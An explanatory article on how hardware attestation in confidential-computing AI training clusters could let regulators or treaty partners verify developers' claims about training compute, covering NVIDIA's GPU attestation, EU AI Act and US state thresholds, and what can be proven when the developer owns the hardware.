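# Using attested confidential training clusters to prove claims about AI training runs

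## What an attested training cluster is and why it is being built

An attested training cluster is a large group of AI chips whose hardware encrypts the data it processes and signs statements identifying the software each machine started. It uses confidential computing, which chip makers developed so that a company could process secrets on computers that somebody else runs. An administrator of such a computer can switch it off or refuse to run a job, but is not supposed to be able to read the job's memory. Intel and AMD build the feature into server processors (CPUs). NVIDIA added it to its graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) with the Hopper generation, and is now extending it from single GPUs to whole racks.

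Apart from keeping secrets, the signed statements might also help enforce laws that depend on how much computation goes into an AI model. The EU AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models once training passes 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none of them has an independent technical way to check those figures. Evidence signed by the chips could be part of such a check. The developer would then be the prover, the party making a claim about its training run. The verifier, who has to decide whether to believe the claim, would be a regulator, auditor or treaty partner. The operator is whoever runs the machines and has physical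 and administrative access to them, which may be a cloud company or the prover itself.

### How a training run is spread over a cluster

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts with useless values and improves them by repeating the same steps. The chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the words that came next, and calculate which direction to change each weight to reduce the error. Together, these directions are called the gradient. Software called the optimizer uses the gradient to adjust each weight slightly, and then the next batch begins. Developers measure the amount of text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

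Consider a run on 16,384 accelerators (GPUs or comparable AI chips), each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (FLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic. For 60 days they train a model of 400 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so at full speed this cluster could perform

$$16{,}384 \times 10^{15} \times 5{,}184{,}000 \approx 8.5 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP.}$$

Real runs fall well short of that maximum because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and for one another.

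At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 800 gigabytes. An NVIDIA H200, one of the Hopper GPUs, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the developer has to split the model across several chips. If 128 accelerators share one copy, the cluster holds 128 copies, each processing a different part of the batch. The copies must combine their gradients before each weight update, or they would become 128 different models. If a batch contains 16 million tokens, the run needs 875,000 of these exchanges, roughly one every six seconds for two months.

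GPUs in the same server of eight, or the same rack of 72 in newer designs, exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Data going farther passes through the same kind of network cards, cables and switches that link ordinary servers.

A cluster this size also has so much hardware that some of it is likely to fail during a run. The training software therefore periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, and usually of the optimizer's internal state, from which the run can resume. With Adam, a widely used optimizer, and 32-bit numbers, a checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or 4.8 terabytes for this model. The software stores checkpoints outside the accelerators, so the weights, which the developer most wants to keep secret, leave the chips repeatedly during the run. Protecting them only while they are on the chips would do little to keep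 them secret.

### One machine, from power-on to signed report

A computer starts its software in layers, and each layer controls the ones after it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the sequence. Code in read-only memory on the CPU always runs first. It starts the firmware, which initializes the memory and attached devices. The firmware loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. On a cloud machine, a hypervisor then divides the computer into virtual machines (VMs), each of which looks to its tenant like a whole computer. Normally the hypervisor can read everything inside every VM.

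There are two ways to guard this sequence, and most confidential systems use both. In a secure boot, each layer checks a digital signature on the next one and refuses to start it if the signature is missing or wrong. A measured boot keeps a record. Before each stage runs, the machine computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the code changes. This is a measurement. The hardware folds each new one into a register that already contains the earlier ones:

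$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i))$$

Here $c_i$ is the code of stage $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choosing. If someone tampers with the bootloader, the final value will differ from the expected one, and no code that loads later can restore the expected value.

All of this assumes that the root of trust is sound, meaning the keys, circuits and first code on which everything later depends. For NVIDIA's GPUs, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a key fused onto the chip and a secure boot that accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks changes to it until the next reset. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the private half of the key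 is installed during manufacture and is never visible to software, firmware or the host computer. An attacker who extracted it could forge everything that depends on it.

Next the operator's hypervisor starts a confidential virtual machine (VM), whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that no software can reach. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but it can read the VM's memory only in encrypted form. Gloria Z notes that it can still track the pattern of which addresses the VM uses. A confidential VM is one form of trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to prevent other software on the machine, including the operator's, from reading or changing its contents. An older form, Intel's SGX, protected a single process and needed software written specially for it. A confidential VM can hold an entire operating system and ordinary programs, which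 is a large part of why running AI training in one is plausible. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's confidential mode needs one of the two on the host.

The GPU is a separate chip from the CPU, and an operator could tap the wires between them. When the GPU's driver loads inside the confidential VM, it and the GPU's firmware agree on a secret key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a standard method for doing so over a connection that others can monitor. The two chips then pass data through a "bounce buffer", an area of unprotected memory that both can access and that holds only encrypted data. The GPU also closes its debugging port, limits remote maintenance tools to basic information about the card's health, and turns off the performance counters that engineers use to study programs, since an observer could infer things about the workload from them.

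The machine can now produce evidence in the form of two attestation reports, one for each chip. Each report states measurements and is signed with a key held in the chip and certified by the chip's vendor. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes both procedures. For Intel's TDX, the confidential VM obtains a report of its boot measurements and passes it to the quoting enclave, a small protected program on the host. The enclave signs the report with an attestation key, and a second key, certified by Intel, authenticates the attestation key. For a Hopper GPU, the procedure is as follows.

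1. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
2. The GPU collects its measurements, adds the nonce, and signs the result with an attestation key that it generated while booting. The permanent identity key inside the chip has signed the public half of that attestation key.
3. The verifier follows the chain of certificates from the attestation key, through the identity key, up to NVIDIA, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has lost its validity.
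4. With the key established as genuine, the verifier checks the signature on the report itself.
5. The report identifies the GPU's driver and firmware. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, meaning the measurements that approved software should produce, and compares them with the report one at a time.

If everything matches, the verifier concludes that a real NVIDIA GPU is running in confidential mode with known firmware. The report must contain the nonce, a number the verifier has just chosen, so an operator cannot reuse an old report. Without the nonce, an operator could boot approved software on Monday, save the report, then boot something else on Tuesday and send Monday's report.

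Two details matter more for an outside verifier than for an ordinary cloud customer. The first is that, in the procedure Schambach and colleagues describe, software inside the confidential VM challenges the GPU. An outsider can rely on that software's verdict only if the CPU's report shows that the right checking software was running. Alternatively, the CPU and GPU reports can be sent together, and NVIDIA runs a service that examines such a bundle. The second detail is the source of the reference values. NVIDIA publishes them for its own driver and firmware, but nobody publishes them for a developer's private training code. Someone the verifier trusts would have to build that code from known source and compute the measurement.

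An attestation report also describes only one moment, usually start-up. NVIDIA says attestation is typically a one-time event at the beginning of a job, so a valid report from day one does not show what the machine did over the next 60 days. Even at start-up, the boot measurements can be incomplete. Many data centres, for example, use software called Kubernetes to distribute jobs across machines, and Schambach and colleagues note that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a running confidential VM. Their remedy adds a module to the VM's kernel that hashes the machine-learning program itself, and a service that releases decryption keys only if that hash is on an approved list.

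### Why developers want it

The weights in the example take up 800 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary disk. A thief who copies them gets the product of two months of training on 16,384 chips. Encryption in storage and on the network is routine, but the chips have to compute on unencrypted numbers. On a conventional machine, anyone who controls the operating system can read the weights during that computation.

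NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the commercial problem as a lack of trust among three parties. The model owner cannot be sure that the cloud company's administrators will leave the weights alone, the cloud company cannot be sure that the customer's software is harmless, and the owners of private data trust neither of them. NVIDIA proposes delivering the model in encrypted form and having a key server release the decryption key only after the machine has passed attestation, so that the cloud company cannot read the model it hosts.

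The other motive is security against governments. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a scale of five security levels for model weights from the research institute RAND. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models so dangerous that the owner must expect theft attempts by state-backed groups or by the most capable states themselves. For those levels RAND strongly recommends confidential computing where it is available, with protection against physical attack, encryption keys that never leave the TEE, and code that auditors have examined and signed in advance. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the owner of such a model may want to keep the weights sealed from the start of pretraining, so that even its staff have no direct access. This is the most direct argument for using confidential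 computing in the *training* cluster and not only in the machines that serve the finished model, but the paper makes it only in passing. The paper is about serving, and it doesn't cover the connections between accelerators.

A verifier could use equipment that others already have reason to pay for. Gloria Z thinks this is the main attraction, because companies already sell private AI services built on TEEs and verification could start from those working systems without waiting for new chips. However, the equipment was designed for a different threat. Nertney and Mandakolathur put "sophisticated physical attacks" outside what NVIDIA's confidential mode is meant to withstand. A customer of a reputable cloud company can probably accept that limit, but it is harder for a verifier to accept when the prover owns the building that houses the hardware.

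### What "cluster-wide" adds, and what exists today

If each of the 16,384 accelerators ran in the single-GPU version of confidential mode, there would be 16,384 separate confidential VMs, each with its own pair of reports. They would exchange gradients every few seconds over connections that confidential mode does not protect. In NVIDIA's zero-trust architecture, network links between applications are outside the trust boundary, and the applications have to set up their own secure channels.

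Cluster-wide attestation would have to close that gap by encrypting the links and including the switches in the evidence. It would also have to show that the parts belong together, because valid reports alone prove that genuine chips exist somewhere, but not that those chips are running this job. In a relay attack, a machine forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere and passes off the answer as its own. In a substitution attack, the operator swaps a component for one the verifier did not intend to accept. In the abstract of a talk on 23 June 2026, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed binding separate components together to prevent these attacks as an open problem.

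How far the hardware has got depends on the scale. The table gives the position in early October 2026.

| Scale | Hardware | Status of confidential mode | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | H100 (Hopper) | General release, February 2024 | Not applicable |
| One GPU | B200 (Blackwell) | General release, August 2025 | Not applicable |
| One server | 8 Hopper GPUs, 4 switches | In general release by August 2025 | NVLink unencrypted |
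| One server | 8 B200 GPUs | Supported, probably since 2026 | NVLink encrypted |
| One rack | Vera Rubin NVL72, 72 GPUs | Announced January 2026, in production | NVLink encrypted, according to NVIDIA |
| Many racks | Vera Rubin | Topic of a talk in June 2026 | No published details or tests |

NVIDIA announced general availability for single-GPU configurations of the H100 in its February 2024 release notes (NVIDIA, 2024) and of the B200 in its August 2025 release notes (NVIDIA, 2025).

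GPU confidential computing already supports workloads on several GPUs within one server. The August 2025 release notes list a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one confidential VM eight Hopper GPUs and the four switches between them. NVIDIA's announcement of the mode adds that attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. The mode's weakness is that data crosses NVLink between the GPUs unencrypted. Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy was therefore out of date in stating that GPU confidential computing does not yet support workloads on more than one GPU, a claim taken from an earlier proposal by Petrie and colleagues. Ansari's broader conclusion is better supported: frontier runs use far more chips than these modes cover, and TEEs cannot yet attest a full run.

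White papers can describe features before they are supported, so it helps to check the release notes too. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper of August 2025 describes a mode in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs share a confidential VM with NVLink encrypted, but the release notes from the same month list support for only one Blackwell GPU per VM and describe the limit as temporary. NVIDIA has since added multi-GPU support. The *Release Notes* for its confidential-container software list the B200 with several GPUs, provided that all the GPUs in the server are assigned to a single confidential VM. These notes are undated, but they require version 26.3.1 of a companion program, which suggests they date from 2026. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user also reports eight-GPU B200 systems working with full NVLink encryption.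 One forum post is weak evidence, but this user had tried and failed to get the feature working before the release.

Two generations of NVIDIA racks look alike from outside but differ in their support for confidential computing. The widely used Blackwell racks pair their GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace CPU, and NVIDIA's technical overview of its Rubin platform lists confidential computing as not available on Grace. Grace's successor, Vera, supports it, so NVIDIA calls the Vera Rubin NVL72 the first rack-scale TEE. VentureBeat's coverage of the announcement at CES in January 2026 reported encryption on every connection among the rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other cloud providers as adopters of NVIDIA's confidential computing, though not necessarily on these racks. These sources describe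 the product but do not report any test of the rack's confidential mode.

The existing tests measure how much confidential mode slows models answering queries, not training. NVIDIA ran a model of 397 billion parameters on Blackwell Ultra GPUs and lost between 1.0 and 7.5 percent of throughput with confidential mode on. It does not give the number of GPUs, but at one byte per parameter the model is too big for one of them, so the test must have used several. Schambach and colleagues measured a far larger loss, 35 to 63 percent of throughput, with a model of 8 billion parameters on a single H200. The loss shrank as the batch grew. Job size and software tuning help explain the difference between the two results. Encryption adds a delay each time the CPU hands the GPU a piece of work, so small jobs slow down most, and NVIDIA had tuned its software to reduce that delay. Neither test shows how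 much training would slow down when thousands of GPUs have to combine gradients every six seconds.

The example run would need 2,048 eight-GPU servers or 228 Vera Rubin racks, and most of its difficulties lie in the connections between them. Large clusters commonly use a feature called GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. The August 2025 release notes list it as incompatible with confidential computing, and do not include it among the features that NVIDIA might enable later. On that hardware, gradients travelling between servers therefore have to pass through the CPU's memory. In their abstract, Nertney and Gilson promise a "multi-node solution" for Vera Rubin, but give no figures for its speed or the number of racks it can join.

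## Stating the claim that has to be proved

A chip can sign the hash of its firmware, but laws are not written in terms of hashes, so someone must first restate the rule as a claim that the signed evidence could confirm or refute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, does this for a range of possible rules by expressing each one as a property of the models, data and code that a developer used. For example, a rule might require developers to disclose every frontier model and its training compute. Architecture and training data together determine the compute, so a verifier who can identify both can check each disclosed figure. Verifying compliance also requires showing that no undisclosed frontier model exists, which evidence about the disclosed models cannot establish.

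### Five claims and the evidence each needs

One accurate record is enough to prove some claims about training. Other claims also require completeness, meaning the evidence covers all relevant computation, not only the part the prover chose to show.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Is one honest record enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The run used at least X FLOP | A genuine record of X FLOP of work that went into the model | Yes |
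| The run used at most X FLOP | A record of all work that went into the model, and grounds for believing that nothing is missing | No. The evidence must be complete for the model |
| The run used this code on this data | Measurements of the code and hashes of the data, tied to the checkpoints they produced | Yes for "used this data", no for "used only this data" |
| Only these chips contributed | A list of attested chips, and evidence about everything that entered the cluster from outside | No. The evidence must be complete for the run |
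| The developer made no other large run | An account of how every chip the developer controls spent its time, and grounds for believing that there are no hidden chips | No. The evidence must be complete for the developer |

The second claim is much harder to prove than the first. By a common approximation from model size and amount of text, the example run takes about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP over 60 days, so at a steady pace it passes 10^25 on the eighteenth day. A developer can prove it used at least 10^25 with genuine records of the first 18 days, since anything it leaves out could only raise the total. Even records of all 60 days would not prove that it used at most 10^26, because the developer might have trained the model for another six months and withheld those records. An accuser needs only one authentic record of 2 × 10^26 FLOP to refute the second claim, no matter who supplied it.

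Proving an upper limit does not require measuring the work. The 16,384 accelerators in the example cannot exceed 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days at their peak 16-bit rate. If the verifier accepts that only those chips contributed, and only for those 60 days, the run stayed below 10^26 FLOP whatever code it executed. The difficulty is then in proving which chips contributed and for how long. The argument also depends on which operations count, because the EU counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, and Hopper GPUs perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. If the accelerators in the example can do the same, their limit rises to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP and the argument fails.

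Proving that a training run used only the declared code and data takes more evidence than proving that it used them. A record that ties a licensed dataset to a checkpoint can show that the developer trained on it. A regulator is more likely to ask whether the developer excluded something, such as instructions for making pathogens, and proving that requires a record of every batch from the initial weights to the final ones. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to violations that need a lot of compute, so the methods would cover a rule on 90 percent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule on all of it, because a developer can train on the last few documents with very little compute.

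The claim that there was no other large run covers all of the developer's chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a data centre operator might support it through compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, lets the verifier check the entries, and then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Attestation could make those entries more trustworthy, but a known chip's signature is no evidence about chips in an undeclared building. Baker and colleagues therefore treat hidden data centres as a separate problem, for which they also consider whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They judge a verification scheme by its weakest part, since a developer that wants to cheat will do so where detection is least likely.

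### Thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This is the lowest threshold now in force for the most powerful models. The figure is unchanged in the text consolidated on 27 July 2026, which is on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can amend the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

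According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must supply the information that demonstrates this. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They say developers should estimate the total before the main pretraining run begins, so the developer in the example would have to notify the Commission before any chip had signed any record of the run. Its notification would be a forecast, which signed records could later confirm or correct.

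The guidelines also let a developer choose its own estimation method as long as, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that reports 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still have followed the guidance on estimates. The margin does not change the threshold, but it makes a mismatch of this size between a report and an attested record weak evidence of bad faith.

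A developer that notifies the EU is claiming that it used at least 10^25 FLOP, which is the easy kind of claim to prove. A developer that puts its model below that threshold files no notification, although the guidelines tell it to keep monitoring its compute. A dishonest developer would want to claim that it used at most 10^25 FLOP, but it only has to make that claim to the Commission if the Commission asks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026 and that its AI Office sent the first binding requests for information on 29 August. Those requests concerned safety, security, transparency and copyright. The Commission can also fine developers for false answers, evaluate a model itself, and designate a model that nobody notified.

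Three American states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. California did so first, in SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same figure. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The example run would fall below the threshold in all three states if only its pretraining counted.

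California and New York let developers determine for themselves whether a model crosses the compute threshold. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 1 January 2028, which the law firm Cooley (2026) calls a significant change from self-reported compliance. The change is smaller for compute. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the bill became law, says auditors must evaluate whether the developer follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. It does not list an independent count of FLOP. Auditors do get access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026) and could perhaps ask for compute records. But a developer whose own count puts all its models below 10^26 FLOP does not count as a frontier developer, so it is not audited. Illinois thus relies on self-reporting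 to determine whether the rest of the law applies.

Treaty proposals set much lower thresholds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race toward superintelligence, has published a draft agreement that would ban training above a "strict threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. A ban depends on the claims that need completeness, because each country would have to show that it had declared all of its runs and that none exceeded the limit.

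The lower the limit, the smaller the gap in the records that could hide a violation. At full speed, the example cluster needs 71 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, seven days for 10^25 and 17 hours for 10^24. A slower violation needs few chips, since about 490 accelerators working at the pace of the example run could perform 10^24 FLOP in 60 days. Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for thousands of chips working for several months, so verifying MIRI's limit would mean detecting violations smaller than those the methods were designed for. They also warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not be able to tell small violations from statistical noise.

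### What counts toward the total

"The compute used to train the model" can include compute for several kinds of work. Developers pretrain the model on collected text and use existing models to write synthetic training data. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. They abandon some experiments, and they often keep fine-tuning a model after its release.

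Suppose the developer in the example does all of this in the amounts below. All the figures except the one for pretraining are invented. The last column follows the definition in Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

| Work | FLOP | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
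|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.4 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | 3.0 × 10^25 | Counts | Not named |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Abandoned experiments | 2.0 × 10^25 | Does not count if people only learned lessons from it | Not named |
| Fine-tuning after release | 1.0 × 10^25 | Probably counts | Counts |

The items that California's definition names add up to 7.4 × 10^25, below the state's threshold. If generating the synthetic data is part of "the original training run", the total is 10.4 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Even perfect records from every chip would not settle which total applies, because the definition is unclear about whether synthetic data generation counts. Illinois leaves the same question open. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, its total includes the original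 run and any material modifications to an earlier model.

Under the European Commission's more specific guidelines, developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. Reinforcement learning falls under this general rule because it updates the model's weights, and the attempts it generates resemble private synthetic data. The guidelines exempt the compute used to train a reward model, the separate model that often scores these attempts. They do not mention the compute used to run it, which would probably count under the general rule.

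It is less clear whether later fine-tuning counts. The Act's preamble refers to activities "prior to deployment", but under the guidelines developers should monitor the total over the model's entire lifecycle, including their own further development after release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than one third of the original training compute. A claim of "at least" is useful here. If the original developer could prove that it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a company that had used 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning would know that it was under a third.

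Under these definitions, a claim of "at most" requires broader evidence, because a record that begins when the training cluster starts up would miss any earlier compute that counts. Synthetic data may have been generated months before, on other chips in another data centre. A developer might also split a long run in two and begin the second half from the weights that the first half produced. The guidelines prevent this from lowering the total by adding the compute used to produce any starting weights, but the verifier then needs evidence of where those weights came from.

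Exclusions cause the opposite problem. Under the guidelines, a developer need not count research whose only benefit was what people learned from it, or failed synthetic-data experiments whose results it discarded. If the verifier already has a trustworthy total for all the chips, the developer has to argue for subtracting part of it, and has a motive to label useful work as a failed experiment. A similar question arises when training becomes unstable and the developer discards a week's progress, then resumes from an older checkpoint. That week's work did not affect the final model's weights, so there is a good case for excluding it, but to subtract it safely the verifier needs the chain of checkpoints that shows where the run resumed.

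### A true claim may still miss the aim

Baker and colleagues caution that proving a technical claim may not achieve the purpose of the rule. Even if a verifier can establish that a model took fewer than X operations to train, someone still has to show, by separate analysis, that models below X are safe enough. For example, when a developer uses distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, the EU's counting guidelines leave out the compute used to train the larger model. The smaller model can therefore inherit much of its ability from a very large run and still have a small total of its own. A developer could honestly prove that total without easing a regulator's worry about what the model can do.

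In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Scher and Thiergart use a limit on pretraining compute as a stand-in because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to support a better rule. They expect that agreements may later have to cover post-training and the running of finished models.

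There is still a practical case for keeping compute thresholds. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy, but compute combines model size and amount of data in one number that developers can estimate before training starts. The EU also does not rely on that number alone. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that its model does not belong in that class. In either case, the dispute would mainly be about what the model can do, and an attested FLOP count would be only a small part of the evidence.

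## What changes when the party being checked owns the hardware

To prove any of these claims, a developer would start with the same kind of attestation report that cloud customers use today. But a regulator relying on that report is in a weaker position than a customer. A customer can withhold a secret if the report is wrong. The regulator has no such secret, and the developer it is checking may own the chips, write the code and choose which reports to hand over.

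In the standard vocabulary, as set out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025), a machine supplies evidence, somebody checks it, and a "relying party" acts on the result. In a draft published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the relying party can be a key broker, a server that gives out decryption keys. A regulator can rely on the same result but has no key to give out.

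### What a failed check costs

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a recent example of key release, the Weight Custody Manifest. The company OPAQUE published this standard for developers who let customers run their models on machines the customers control. As in NVIDIA's zero-trust architecture, the weights travel encrypted, and the receiving machine gets the decryption key only if it passes attestation. The key broker sends the key in a form that only the attested software can open.

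If an operator holds the example model's 800 gigabytes of encrypted weights and boots altered software to copy them, the check fails and the copy is unreadable. The weights stay protected without anyone having to catch the operator, prove what it did or punish it. This works only as long as nobody extracts the hardware's secrets. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature cannot show whether an attacker has taken the signing key from the chip. The standard is also at an early stage. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate Intel and AMD servers, but its public test suite uses synthetic evidence and skips the GPU's cryptography.

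Suppose the developer trains the model on its own cluster and a regulator asks for attestation reports. The developer already has the weights in readable form. If a report is wrong or never arrives, training continues. Any penalty, such as a fine, has to come from outside the machines.

Some proposals would let the verifier withhold something the hardware needs. In the version of offline licensing that Baker and colleagues describe, chips slow themselves down unless they regularly receive a signed confirmation, which the verifier issues after examining records of their work, so an undeclared cluster would soon become useless. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) instead considers controlling the connections between chips. Chips would encrypt all their outgoing traffic, and whoever issued the decryption keys could limit how many chips work together.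 With keys for only 1,024 accelerators, the example run would take about 960 days instead of 60.

Both ideas need chips that enforce the restriction even against their owner, and Baker and colleagues say that making chips tamper-proof enough for this would be a major technical challenge. They also warn that a verifier could abuse the power to disable someone else's chips. One remedy is to require several parties to approve disabling them. In a milder version, a small set of the prover's own chips would issue the licences, and the verifier would monitor every request. The verifier would then know which clusters were running but could not stop them.

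### Why a regulator has to ask more of the same report

A cloud customer is guarding against a dishonest operator who, in Gloria Z's description, wants to cut corners commercially, while a treaty partner is guarding against a state that wants to train models in secret. That state may have had access to the data centre long before any inspector arrived, and it also supplies the code. A customer can compare the measurement in the report with that of its own program, which it has no reason to distrust, but a regulator has to find out what another party's program does, perhaps without seeing the source. For that case, Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier simulate a compliant start-up together inside a confidential environment, to produce the reference value that the measurement is compared with.

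The prover also controls physical access. A cloud company's guards and cameras protect its customers, but a prover that owns the building controls the security there and can take as long as it likes to tamper with a chip.

If a customer receives no report, it sends no key and loses only time. A regulator, however, can't tell from a missing report whether the chip has failed or is training an undeclared model with its confidential mode turned off. An agreement can settle in advance how to treat such gaps. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes sealed data centres in shipping containers, whose location the owner could keep secret. If a container lost contact for more than an agreed number of seconds, the owner would have to bring it in for reinspection. A rule this strict would often catch honest developers too, because chips in a large cluster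 fail routinely, but a more tolerant rule would leave room for cheating. If the rule excused one percent of the example cluster, 164 accelerators could go unreported at any moment, and at the example run's pace they could perform 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP in 60 days.

A customer needs good reports only from the machines that will receive its key, because whatever the operator runs elsewhere runs without the customer's secret. A regulator checking an "at least" claim is in much the same position, but an "at most" claim also depends on what else the prover ran. Good reports from 2,000 of the example cluster's 2,048 servers provide no evidence about the other 48, and even on an attested server the hypervisor could start a second virtual machine that the attested one cannot detect. Since the prover chooses what to show, Baker and colleagues want system software that issues a certificate for every job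 and prevents the prover from deleting any certificate undetected.

The assurance also has to last longer, because a regulator needs evidence about all 60 days, while a customer checks the machine before sending the key and needs protection for as long as the machine holds the secret. Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that approved firmware was present throughout. A firmware update could make secure boot impossible to turn off, a hardware counter could record any time the chip spent running without approved firmware, or the verifier could send queries at random times and require answers before anyone could swap the approved software back in. Random queries may be impractical if the cluster has no outside connection.

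The need for assurance also continues after the run ends, because someone who extracts a chip's signing key two years later can sign a false record of the run. A verifier can guard against this by collecting hashes of the records during training, since a record forged later would not match them.

Finally, a customer who checks a report is usually protecting its own data, so nothing has to be hidden from the customer during the check. But a developer under inspection wants to keep its weights, code and training data from the verifier. States have blocked inspections for similar reasons. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he worried they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers. The verifier may have secrets too, such as tests that the developer could prepare for if it knew them.

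### Confidentiality, integrity and completeness

When the party being checked owns the hardware, three easily confused properties can hold or fail separately. *Confidentiality* means named outsiders cannot learn the protected data from the machines, beyond what its owner chooses to release. *Integrity* means every entry in the record correctly describes a computation that happened, including its program and inputs. *Completeness* means every computation within a stated scope has an entry. The scope might be one model, one cluster or everything a developer owns.

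A cluster of two servers, A and B, is enough to show that each property can hold without the other two.

| What happens | Confidentiality | Integrity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner seals both servers off from outsiders and gives the regulator an invented log for server A | Yes | No | No |
| Server A runs a public program on public data and signs evidence of the result. Nobody records what server B does | No | Yes | No |
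| Meters record every hour in which either server is busy, but the owner labels some training as customer queries. Outsiders can read the unencrypted traffic | No | No | Yes |

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a practical design that also separates integrity from confidentiality. The design is for differentially private training, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person's data. An ordinary GPU holds the dataset and does most of the computation, while a TEE keeps a trusted copy of the model and the optimizer's state. At each step, the TEE uses hidden randomness to decide whether to recompute some or all of the gradient on the same batch. If the GPU's result differs by more than a set tolerance, the TEE stops the training. At the end, it issues a certificate for the finished model. The certificate is evidence of integrity even though the dataset sits outside the TEE.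 However, it covers only that run, and the GPU's owner may have done others.

Gloria Z argues that "you can't have privacy without integrity" because a TEE protects data only while the data is inside it. A program that sends all its data to another server destroys the user's privacy without breaking any encryption, so the user has to know which program is running. This is right for anyone whose secrets are on somebody else's machine, but the owner in the table's first row keeps its secrets on its own hardware. It must still make sure its software does not leak, and it can do this while giving the regulator a false record. Privacy requires integrity that the owner of the secret can check, and a developer with its own cluster can check it without showing a regulator anything.

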